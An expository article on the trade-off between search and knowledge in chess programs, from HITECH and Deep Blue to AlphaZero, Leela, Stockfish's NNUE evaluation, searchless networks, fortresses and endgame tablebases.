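A team under Hans Berliner at Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine fast search with chess knowledge in a machine called HITECH, which Berliner told the Los Angeles Times was "both smart and fast". The newspaper's *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess* reported that in 1985 HITECH could analyse 175,000 moves per second, which its makers said was 50% more than any rival machine.

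HITECH managed this by separating the choice of knowledge from its use. Before each search, a slower program analyzed the position on the board and picked the patterns that seemed relevant, such as those for a particular pawn structure. It loaded these into special circuits, which checked every position for them without slowing the search much. The weakness was that patterns picked for the position on the board might no longer fit a position ten plies later.

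HITECH earned a master's rating within five months of starting to play. In 1988 it beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match, and in 1990 it had the best result of all 28 participants in a Dutch tournament between computers and people. The human players included David Bronstein, who had once drawn a world championship match (Berliner, 1990, *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*).

HITECH's main rival, Deep Thought, came from the same university. A group of students that included Feng-hsiung Hsu built it, putting much of what Belle did on a single chip, and it won the 1989 computer world championship. Capable chess experts tried to improve its evaluation function, but several rounds of changes brought no significant gain, and some made the machine weaker. Hsu reported this in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991),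 a discussion by five computer chess researchers. He thought the experts had introduced their prejudices along with their expertise. His remedy was to let people say which features mattered, such as isolated pawns, and to set most of the weights by statistical analysis of a large collection of good games.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought after members of the team moved to IBM. People usually describe Deep Blue as brute force, and *BYTE* magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997) argued that its creators had always gone to extraordinary lengths to exploit speed. The first machine in the line, ChipTest, evaluated 50,000 positions per second. Deep Blue averaged about 200 million by IBM's figures, so speed doubled about once a year for about twelve years. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compares this with about two positions per second for Kasparov.

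Each of the 480 chips in the 1997 version of Deep Blue could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, according to Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Together they could in theory have searched about a billion a second, but Deep Blue reached only a fraction of that because the 30 computers directing the chips could not keep them all busy. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu later put the average during the match lower still, at 126 million. In a typical three-minute search, Deep Blue examined every line to a depth of about 12 plies and followed forcing lines much further.

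Hsu called the speed of Deep Blue's chips important but secondary, and turned down a faster design as too risky in the time available before the match. The designers gave priority to fitting everything on one chip, including a very large evaluation function. They tried to include every feature that chess books recommend, and added others to deal with known weaknesses of computers. The chip recognised about 8,000 features, most with weights set by hand. An evaluation of this size would have slowed the search enormously in software, but the chip had many circuits that could check different features at the same time. It also ran a quick part of the evaluation first, so it could often skip the slower part when the score was already too high or too low to matter.

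Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under normal tournament conditions, but Kasparov won the match 4 to 2. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and added over a thousand features to the evaluation function. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997, 3½ to 2½.

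The team improved Deep Blue's speed and knowledge together, so the two matches cannot show which improvement led to the better result in 1997. They also cannot show that Deep Blue was the stronger player that year. It won two games, lost one and drew three, a result that two equal players could easily produce.

Deep Blue's win in the second game shows what its evaluation function contributed. It passed up the chance to win a pawn and placed its pieces better instead. Kasparov thought a computer could not have chosen that move and hinted that a person had intervened. He later withdrew the suggestion, and Klein says even other engines released in 1997 could find the move. In the first game, Kasparov had overestimated the machine. He and his team concluded from a strange rook move that it must have seen a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead, but according to Hsu, a bug caused the move.

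### When knowledge is worth its cost

Deep Blue's designers could include so much chess knowledge because their chips applied it quickly. In an ordinary program, every feature that the evaluation function checks takes time and leaves less for search. Adding knowledge therefore makes the program stronger only if the better judgement helps more than the shallower search hurts.

Suppose a programmer writes a new evaluation function that improves a program by 100 Elo points when both versions examine the same number of positions, but halves the number it can examine per second. What the halving costs depends on how much the program was searching to begin with. Laskos's matches with Houdini give the cost at several budgets:

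| Positions per move, old evaluation | Elo cost of halving them | Net effect of the new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | −203 |
| 64,000 | 179 | −79 |
| 1.0 million | 115 | −15 |
| 4.1 million | 79 | +21 |
| 16.4 million | 68 | +32 |

The same knowledge makes the slowest program about 200 points weaker and the fastest one about 30 points stronger. It starts to help somewhere between one and four million positions per move. For Belle, which gained very roughly 90 points from each doubling of speed, the new evaluation would barely have made up for the slower search. This helps to explain why programmers of the time so often preferred speed.

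The example's assumption that the knowledge is worth 100 points at every depth is doubtful. A rule that penalises a piece open to a fork loses most of its value once the search is deep enough to reach the fork, while a rule about an endgame 30 moves away keeps its value much longer. Knowledge becomes more useful relative to extra search on a faster machine only if its value falls more slowly than the value of extra search.

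In 1990, Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Campbell and Carl Ebeling compared HITECH with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. They ran both programs at six search depths and had all twelve combinations play one another. Lotech gained more from each extra ply than HITECH did. Taken at face value, this means that HITECH's extra knowledge lost some of its value as depth increased.

Berliner and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. They found that once both programs searched deeply enough to handle ordinary tactics, the more knowledgeable one won almost every time at equal depth, and a little extra search could not close the gap. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gains per ply, and the matches were too short to show which is the better guide. A comparison at equal depth also leaves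 out the time that the extra knowledge takes, which a program could otherwise use to search deeper.

In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) studied the trade-off between search and knowledge in chess, Othello and checkers. They measured it with what they called a noisy oracle, a source of answers that is sometimes wrong. The results supported a revised graph of how search and knowledge can replace each other. Earlier chess experiments seemed to contradict the graph because they showed strength rising linearly with search depth. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that those results were misleading and came from properties of chess and of chess programs.

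Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that each further ply of search helped less in Othello and checkers, and Heinz later found the same in chess. Using hand-written knowledge slows the search, so the playing strength lost to that slowdown drops as machines get faster. The experiments do not establish whether the benefit of the knowledge also drops, or how quickly.

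Even after desktop computers became much faster than those of the 1980s, a program could compete with the best using a small evaluation function, without every feature a programmer could think of. Fruit, which the French programmer Fabien Letouzey released in 2004, evaluated little more than material, the placement and mobility of the pieces, pawn structure and king safety. It came second in the 2005 computer world championship, ahead of programs with far more elaborate knowledge. Letouzey had also written an efficient search with few errors, so Fruit's success does not prove that its simple evaluation was the better one.

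### A complaint about engineering

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. But in a discussion that Levinson and colleagues published in 1991, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written a leading chess program, called most current work on computer chess engineering rather than science. Because faster programs reliably won more games, people spent their time making a move generator 10% faster instead of working on programs that learn. After more than 30 years, he complained, nobody understood how search and knowledge interact or what errors they introduce.

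Schaeffer did grant that researchers had learned from chess how far simple search can go. Work on chess had also produced iterative deepening, which other kinds of search program could use. In this method, a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and uses each result to decide which moves to examine first in the next search. Chess had also shown that the standard AI languages and ways of representing knowledge were too slow for a program that has to move on time.

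Tony Marsland replied that competition was itself a scientific method. He said that twenty years of tournaments had shown clearly which ideas worked, and he thought researchers in areas such as translation would benefit from similar contests. In his survey of the same year, he wrote that almost every method respected AI experts had proposed for chess had failed, while apparently mechanical ones had worked. He took this as a sign that many "intellectual and creative" activities come down to basic computation. Chess alone cannot support such a broad claim, because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and most creative work has neither. But the failure of the experts' methods was a real finding about chess that few people had expected.

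Schaeffer also predicted that conventional methods would not beat the world champion in a match for a long time, but they did so six years later. He added that it was easy to set up positions that a program would completely misunderstand, even on a machine 1,000 times as fast. Deep Blue was more than 1,000 times as fast as HITECH was in 1985, but its victory does not refute that second claim. Kasparov had to reach such positions in actual play against an opponent playing to win, and six games gave him few chances.

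Robert Levinson, who chaired the discussion, wanted programs to work more like people do. His program, Morph, looked only one ply ahead and learned patterns from the games it played. It started without even the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. Levinson reported encouraging signs after three months, but gave no results that would allow a comparison with the fast searchers.

Wilkins, who had written PARADISE, said that chess had been good for AI research but that faster hardware had made it much less useful. He saw little point in gaining the last few hundred rating points and recommended Go instead, because he thought a successful Go program would have to plan and would encourage work on learning. He would have preferred a tournament in which the programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game only when the match began. The programs would have to work out which positions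 were good, and nobody could spend years adjusting an evaluation function for them, as Deep Blue's team was about to do for chess.

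## What changed when programs learned their knowledge?

Deep Blue's designers set most of the weights in its evaluation function by hand. Twenty years later, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess and no advice about how to play. David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and published a fuller account in *Science* a year later. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish and still beat it.

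### Turning search into knowledge

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so its first games were close to random play. It chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, using 800 searches each time. Every position in a finished game then gave the network two things to learn: how the search had divided its visits among the legal moves, and how the game ended. Braun, whose program learns in the same way, trains the network to reduce this quantity (plus some minor terms):

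− Σ π(a) ln p(a) − Σ z(k) ln v(k)

In the first sum, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy's probability for that move. This sum is lowest when the policy matches the search. In the second sum, k is a win, a draw or a loss, z(k) is 1 for the actual result and 0 for the other two, and v(k) is the network's predicted probability of k.

In the earlier example, the policy gave a pawn-winning move a probability of 0.6 and a safer move 0.2. If the search ends with 30% of its visits on the pawn-winning move and 60% on the safer one, training shifts the policy towards 0.3 and 0.6. In similar positions, the network will then give the safer move the higher probability before any search, so the next search will start from a better guess. Plaat's view of knowledge as stored search fits this process well, since the program searches and then stores what it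 found.

The result of the game is a noisier signal, because a player can make 40 good moves and lose through one blunder. Training then labels every position in the game as lost for that player, so the network needs many games for such errors to average out.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours and passed Stockfish's level after about four hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play those games, which would have taken a single chip about five years. Braun's 2026 run played 3.25 million games in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine cost $43.20, not counting the experiments Braun needed to find a good training method.

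### The disputed match

In the first published match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a gap of 100 Elo points. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. The version of Stockfish was a year old. Both sides had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending more time on difficult moves. Stockfish also ran 64 search threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, far too little for that many threads.

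DeepMind answered most of these complaints in the 2018 paper. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of perfect endgame play. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. That is a gap of only 52 rating points, so the first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although slower games also tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish, and it beat Stockfish 8 with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

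The match conditions still left it unclear how much computing each program used. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, on chips designed for neural networks. Stockfish could not have used those chips, and AlphaZero would have been very slow on Stockfish's processors. The matches do show that a program could give up most of its search speed for better knowledge and still win. DeepChess had made a similar trade earlier, but it ran four times slower than its parent program and barely matched its strength.

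DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so other programmers tested the idea by rebuilding it. Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero in 2018 and supplied the computing power for its self-play games. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main competition between chess programs, and it won again in 2020. Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation function then, and the matches were close. Stockfish averaged 49.5 points out of 100 over four finals against Leela up to the middle of 2020.

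### A network that fits alpha-beta search

Stockfish's programmers could not simply replace its evaluation function with a network like Leela's. Large networks run efficiently on graphics cards only if they receive many positions at once, but alpha-beta search usually has to score one position before determining whether to examine the next. Monte Carlo tree search works better with batches, but they still weaken its play. When Braun's program examined 16 positions at a time, it lost about 235 Elo points at 100 searches per move, and perhaps 45 at 1,000.

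The solution came from computer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. In that first version, each input represented where a player's own king was, what another piece was, and where that piece stood. Each player's side of the network had about 41,000 such inputs, but a position activated at most 30 of them, one for each piece other than the kings.

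For each input that is on, the first layer of the network adds a list of 256 numbers to its running totals. Most moves change few inputs. When a knight moves to an empty square, one input goes off and another comes on, so the program subtracts one list from the totals and adds another. A capture needs one more subtraction. Only a king move makes the program recalculate that player's totals from scratch. The later layers need only about 17,000 multiplications, on small whole numbers that a processor can handle many at a time.

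Alpha-beta search suits this arrangement because it makes a move, evaluates the resulting position, takes the move back and tries another. Nearly every position it evaluates differs from the last by a move or two, so most of the first layer's computation can be reused.

The Stockfish team measured a gain of about 90 Elo points from using a neural network to evaluate positions, even though the network was slower than the hand-written evaluation function. The first networks learned from the scores that Stockfish's own searches had given to a very large number of positions. From 2021 the team also used positions that Leela had evaluated, so an alpha-beta program was learning from a program that had learned by playing against itself. By early 2024 the team had removed the hand-written evaluation function altogether.

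### The championship since then

The table gives the result of every TCEC final between Stockfish and Leela. The scores come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* and from a list Uri Blass posted in Uski's (2026) forum thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*.

| Season | Year of final | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
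| 17 | 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 (first with NNUE) | 2020 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 2021 | 53 | 47 |
| 21 | 2021 | 56 | 44 |
| 23 | 2022 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 26 | 2024 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | 2025 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Stockfish has won all nine finals against Leela since it adopted NNUE, averaging 55.4 points. In the first of them, it scored only one point more than in the season before, despite the great anticipation described in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*. A single 100-game match has an error margin of six or seven points either way, so most of the individual results could be luck. Nine wins in a row are less likely to be luck, but they cannot all be credited to NNUE, because both programs kept improving and the hardware changed.

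By 2025 the competition among the programs behind Stockfish was getting closer. Leela reached that year's final only by beating a newcomer called Integral in the last game of the qualifying division, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*. In *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, Chessdom expected at least six programs to compete for a place in the next final.

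In 2026 Leela missed the final, in which Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41. Reckless, a program by Arseniy Surkov, also combines alpha-beta search with a small NNUE network. The result does not show that Leela had become weaker than Reckless. Uski noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in that year's qualifying division. Blass replied that those games were too few to count, but also that Leela had never done as badly in a final against Stockfish as Reckless just had.

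Stockfish won 41 games in the 2026 final, lost 23 and drew 36, whereas 81 games were drawn in its first final against Leela. The organisers choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, and have each program play both sides, because nearly every game from a normal start would be a draw. The drop in draws therefore does not mean that the programs now make more mistakes.

The alpha-beta programs lead at TCEC on the hardware the organisers provide. Leela runs on graphics cards and the others run on ordinary processors, and there is no neutral way to decide how many processors are equivalent to one graphics card.

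### Playing without search

If a network can store what searches have found, it might be able to play well without searching. Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, which gave them about 15 billion scored moves. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

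The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. One reason the researchers gave is that people often resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. When it was winning easily, it predicted a nearly 100% chance of winning for many moves, and could switch between them without making progress. In the online games the team let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the rating does not come entirely from play without search. The network was also given only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

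The program needed no search during a game because Stockfish had already done the searching to produce the scores it learned from. At a twentieth of a second each, those 15 billion scores would take one processor about 24 years to compute. Even so, the network did not reproduce Stockfish's judgement perfectly, and it remained much weaker than Stockfish.

Later work has added back a little search. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 5 million of the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. The network turns each position into a point in a space with many dimensions, and places two positions close together if Stockfish gave them similar chances of winning. The researchers averaged the points for positions in which White can force checkmate, did the same for Black, and drew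 an arrow from Black's average to White's. The program scores a position by how closely its point lines up with that arrow. At each ply, it searches only the three highest-scoring moves.

The network with 41 million parameters was rated 2115 when it searched two plies and 2593 when it searched six. The four extra plies added 203, 115, 105 and 55 points. The second extra ply added little more than half as much as the first, although Hamara and colleagues describe the gains as nearly linear up to the fifth ply. A version with 8 million parameters was 36 to 51 points weaker at every depth, so making the network about five times as large added less than searching one more ply. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish, which was held to a chosen rating and given a twentieth of a second per move, so they are not comparable with those from Lichess.

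A second paper, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025), matched a similar program against Stockfish, with both limited to the same number of plies. At five plies, a version with 41 million parameters won 110 to 90, and one with 0.8 million won 113 to 87. These are small leads over 200 games, and at four plies the smaller version lost 109 to 91. The paper's claim that the program searched far fewer positions than Stockfish is doubtful. The reported maximum of 364 positions per move counts only the positions the program kept, but the program has to run the network on every legal move to find the best three. With 35 legal moves in each position, that would mean more than 4,000 evaluations at five plies, while Stockfish averaged 338 positions.

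### How much search is a better network worth?

Braun's experiments allow a more direct comparison, because two networks of different sizes used the same kind of search. The full network has 6.32 million parameters. Braun trained a smaller one, with about 470,000, on 20 million positions from the full network's self-play. Against Stockfish 13 limited to 20,000 positions per move, they earned these ratings:

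| Network | Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 2,823 |
| Small | 10,000 | 2,697 |
| Small | 100,000 | 2,873 |

If the small network's rating rises steadily between its two search budgets, it needs about 50,000 searches to match the full network's 1,000. The full network achieved a higher rating, 2,925, against a stronger version of Stockfish, and the small network would need about 200,000 searches to match that. Better knowledge was therefore worth between 50 and 200 times as much search, though the range is itself uncertain because each match had only 100 games.

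The small network's searches are also faster, though by less than its size suggests. Braun measured the speed of another network of almost the same size, which had about a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters. It could make 186 searches in the time its teacher needed for 64, so it was only about three times as fast. Moving pieces and updating the tree take time regardless of network size, and graphics cards run very small networks inefficiently. At that speed, the small network in the table would need roughly 17 to 70 times as much computing time per move to match the full one.

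The full network costs more to train, but a programmer pays that cost once, while a program pays for search on every move.

The comparison between HITECH and Lotech suggested that knowledge loses some of its value as search gets deeper. Braun's results do not support this for learned knowledge. One network with 1.33 million parameters trailed its teacher by 176 points when both made 25 searches per move and by 258 when both made 250. Braun attributes the wider gap to deeper search building on a better policy instead of making up for a worse one. The two networks in the table show no clear trend, with the full network about 370 to 420 points stronger at 10,000 searches and about 375 stronger at 100,000.

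### Do networks look ahead internally?

A network might work out future moves while processing the current position, even if the program does not search through future positions one by one. Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of this in Leela's policy network (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They used puzzles in which Leela found the right first move but a much weaker network gave it a probability below 5%. This removed most puzzles in which the right move looks natural.

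Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this reduced the probability the network gave to the correct move. The square where the player's second move would land, two plies after the first, mattered much more than most others. The researchers also trained a small model to identify that second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

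So the network represents moves that have not been played yet, and its choice of first move depends on them. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz (2025) found traces of moves further ahead and of alternative lines, but the behaviour varied greatly from one position to another.

Critics object that this is still not search. A search procedure works in unfamiliar positions and reduces the need for stored knowledge, whereas Leela's network may have learned a huge number of patterns, some of which cover several moves. Retraining the network on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, could test this. A general procedure for looking ahead should carry over easily, while patterns learned from normal games should be much less useful.

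The disagreement is partly about whether to use the word "search" for a pattern that links a sacrifice to the checkmate two moves later. Such a pattern contains information about the future either way. The selected puzzles are also weak evidence of how much looking ahead contributes to Leela's strength in ordinary positions, where the contribution could be small. The experiments do rule out a clean division in which search deals with the future and the network judges only the current position.

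### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds progress back, until a simpler method that makes better use of faster computers overtakes those programs. He named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing. Chess was his first example, because deep search had beaten Kasparov while researchers who relied on human understanding of the game fell behind.

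Deep Blue fits this account only partly, because its chips also checked about 8,000 features that people had chosen. The history of evaluation functions after 2017 fits it much better. Stockfish's programmers spent more than a decade improving a hand-written evaluation function, then discarded it for one that a network had learned.

Braun ran a smaller test on training games that reached a length limit before they were over. The program needed to estimate how these games would have ended. Braun compared estimates from a count of the pieces, which could not learn from training, with estimates from a search guided by the network, which kept learning. Braun then played the games on and measured the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Early in training the two methods were close, with an error of 0.49 for the piece count and 0.44 for the search. At a later stage the piece count's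 error was 0.39 and the search's was 0.19, about half as large.

Programs that learn from self-play still contain a great deal of human design. Besides the pieces on the board, the inputs to Braun's network mark which pieces are giving check, how far ahead each side is in every type of piece, and whether each side has a single bishop, with the two on opposite colours, a feature chess players associate with draws. Braun also set the rules for when a program may resign, and chose which positions to start games from and which to train on most often.

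Such choices can go badly wrong. An earlier version of Braun's program left the last part of very long games out of training and searched those positions less, because they seemed noisy and seemed to use a lot of computation. As a result, the network never learned to finish won games, so more games reached the length limit. The results of those games had to be estimated, and the unreliable estimates made the network even worse. At one stage, more than a third of the positions it was learning from had such an estimate instead of a real result. Sutton would probably call this a familiar mistake, but a person had to find it and change the design.

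More computing alone did not improve Braun's program much either. Near the end of training, nine more hours changed its rating by about three points. Braun thinks a large improvement would probably need changes to the method, such as a bigger network or deeper search during self-play. Both would use more computing, so this is compatible with Sutton's argument, but someone still has to work out how to use it.

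Stockfish is the hardest case for *The Bitter Lesson*. Its evaluation is learned, but people wrote its search, which includes many special rules for skipping moves that are unlikely to matter and looking deeper at those that might. It has beaten Leela, whose search is simpler and relies more on what the network has learned, in nine finals in a row. Yet the Stockfish team uses an enormous amount of computing, rather than strong players' judgment, to choose among the changes programmers propose. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old version and the new one, and the team keeps the changes that win.

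## In which chess positions does search win, and in which does it fail?

The value of search varies from one position to the next, but a rating doesn't show this because it averages over thousands of positions. Looking two plies ahead matters more than any amount of judgement in some positions, while in others a program can examine billions of positions and still give the wrong score.

### One exact reply

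Search helps most in tactical positions, where a single reply can refute a move that looks good. Suppose White's king is on g1 behind three unmoved pawns, and White's only rook, which guards the first rank, can capture an undefended pawn on a7. An evaluation function scores the capture as a pawn won, but a two-ply search finds Black's reply, rook to e1, which is checkmate.

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls such a position a search trap. A player falls into one by making a move that lets the opponent force a win, and the trap's level is the number of plies the opponent then needs. The rook's capture leads to a level-1 trap. A full-width search one ply deeper than the trap's level always finds it.

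Researchers looked for shallow traps in 200 grandmaster games. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of the positions had at least one legal move that led to a trap of level 5 or less. They argued that such traps are very unlikely in Go, because the winner depends on territory across the whole board and a game can't end abruptly. The chess figure includes moves that no grandmaster would consider, such as ignoring an obvious threat of mate. It shows that a sudden loss is often possible in chess, but not how often a good player is tempted to make the losing move.

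The researchers then tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a learned policy. UCT scores moves from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a move into a trap should score close to −1. In a position with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the losing move almost the same as its preferred move, at −0.066 and −0.056. Even when the researchers started the search inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as full-width search needed, the score stayed above −0.15.

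This happens because UCT averages over the lines it samples, and most of them miss one of the opponent's exact moves and so look harmless. UCT also spent nearly 70% of its effort in that trap on positions more than five plies deep, which it didn't need to examine. These results come from only a few boards. Programs such as Leela should do better because a good policy leads the search to the refutation early, but their tactics then depend on what the network has learned.

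### The horizon effect

Full-width search cannot find a loss that lies beyond its depth limit, and it may choose moves that delay the loss past that limit. Berliner, who later built HITECH, named this the horizon effect in the 1970s.

In an invented example, Black's knight has captured a rook in the corner, on a1, and has no safe way out. White's king on c1 needs two moves to win it. The program plays Black and searches exactly four plies:

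| Ply | If Black plays quietly | If Black pushes a pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black makes a quiet move | Black pushes a pawn, attacking a white knight |
| 2 | White's king goes to b2 | White captures the pawn |
| 3 | Black makes a quiet move | Black makes a quiet move |
| 4 | White's king takes the knight | White's king goes to b2 |
| Black's loss | 3 points | 1 point |

The program pushes the pawn because that line seems to save two points, but it loses the pawn and then the knight as well. The knight is still trapped on the program's next turn, so the program may give up a second pawn for the same reason. A six-ply search would show that the first push only delays the loss, but two pawn pushes in a row would hide the loss again. Programmers reduce the problem by making the program search forcing lines more deeply, as Deep Blue did.

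Engines can also miss a win when the losing side can delay it. *Diversifying AI*, a DeepMind study (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), includes a position in which White can force mate but Black has many moves that postpone it. Most engines struggle with it, although a person can see that none of the delays will help.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold because the opponent cannot break through, even with many extra pieces. Search works badly here because no line of play makes progress, and every position the search reaches shows the same large material advantage.

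The best-known example comes from the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a deficit of 29 points by Shannon's values. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and only the bishops can move. All three bishops move on dark squares and all four white pawns stand on light ones, so the bishops can never attack the pawns. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another. White must also leave the pawn on c6 where it is and not capture a rook, which would open the position and lose.

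ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reported that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and that Houdini 5, after searching 34 plies, put Black 24.91 ahead. Both scores are close to a count of the pieces. Under the rules, the game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away, beyond the depth Houdini searched.

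In his article, Frederic Friedel reports that Fritz found the draw within seconds when he removed two of the bishops, but not when he removed only one. Zahavy and colleagues saw the same pattern in a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. Extra bishops give Black more ways to keep moving without repeating a position, but they also add material. When the researchers replaced the second bishop with three pawns, which are worth about as much, Stockfish recognised the draw. With a fourth pawn it failed again, so both the number of possible moves and the amount of material seem to matter.

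Penrose's institute hoped the puzzle would reveal something about human insight. Friedel was unconvinced, because an engine playing White would hold the draw despite its wrong score, though he had not tested older engines. He preferred a position in which an engine's wrong score leads it to play the wrong move. White is already far behind in material and has to give up a bishop with check, then advance five pawns one after another until they form a wall. According to Friedel's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (2017), engines play another move and lose.

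In the same article, Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, suggested that a position cannot be won if several of the best moves have exactly the same score and that score stays stable. Readers answered with a 1981 study by Paul Lamford in which the side that seems shut out can break through. Illescas had also misjudged a fortress of his own, which he composed in 2006 and had to change after finding that Black could get around it. One reader suspected that positions which only look like fortresses are much more common than real ones, which would make engines right to keep trying, but nobody in the discussion had counted them.

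### How well programs handle these positions

Zahavy and colleagues tested engines on several sets of hard puzzles. Their Penrose set contains 53 positions, mostly fortresses and blocked positions. An engine passes one of these if its score after searching is close to the true result. In the other sets, it has to find the right moves.

| Puzzle set | Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | AlphaZero, 100 million searches |
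|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess (560 puzzles) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 79.6% | 87.6% | 66.0% |
| Challenge (15) | 46.7% | 51.3% | 30.0% |
| Penrose (53) | 42.3% | 56.6% | 45.3% |

The researchers chose Lichess puzzles that Stockfish 15 had failed to solve with only 10,000 simulations. Given two minutes, it solved nearly all of them. Its high score is partly a result of Stockfish having also checked the solutions to this set, but it is still far higher than its score on the Penrose set.

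More time helped Stockfish on the Penrose set. But according to the paper's solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws. A program that called every position a draw would have scored 87%, far more than any engine in the test.

A chess program can learn the missing knowledge. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero that started half of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without being told the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 3.6% to 96.2%. When they trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions from the set and tested it on the other 17, it got 15 right. When they instead held back the original Penrose position and its 16 variations and trained it on the rest, it got only 2 of those 17 right, although 15 of them are draws. It had apparently learned particular kinds of blockade rather than the general idea that a side that cannot break through cannot win.

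Newer networks seem to recognise some fortresses in ordinary games. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. At one point Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored itself seven pawns ahead, and its score stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves. The researchers' largest network, without any search, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. They selected this example, so it does not show how often their networks judge fortresses correctly.

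In the 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18, the Stockfish team says that the program evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, partly because it now adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search. The notes include no figures.

### Endgame tablebases

When few pieces remain, a program can replace both search and judgement with a stored answer. An endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate:

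1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new marks. The remaining positions are draws.

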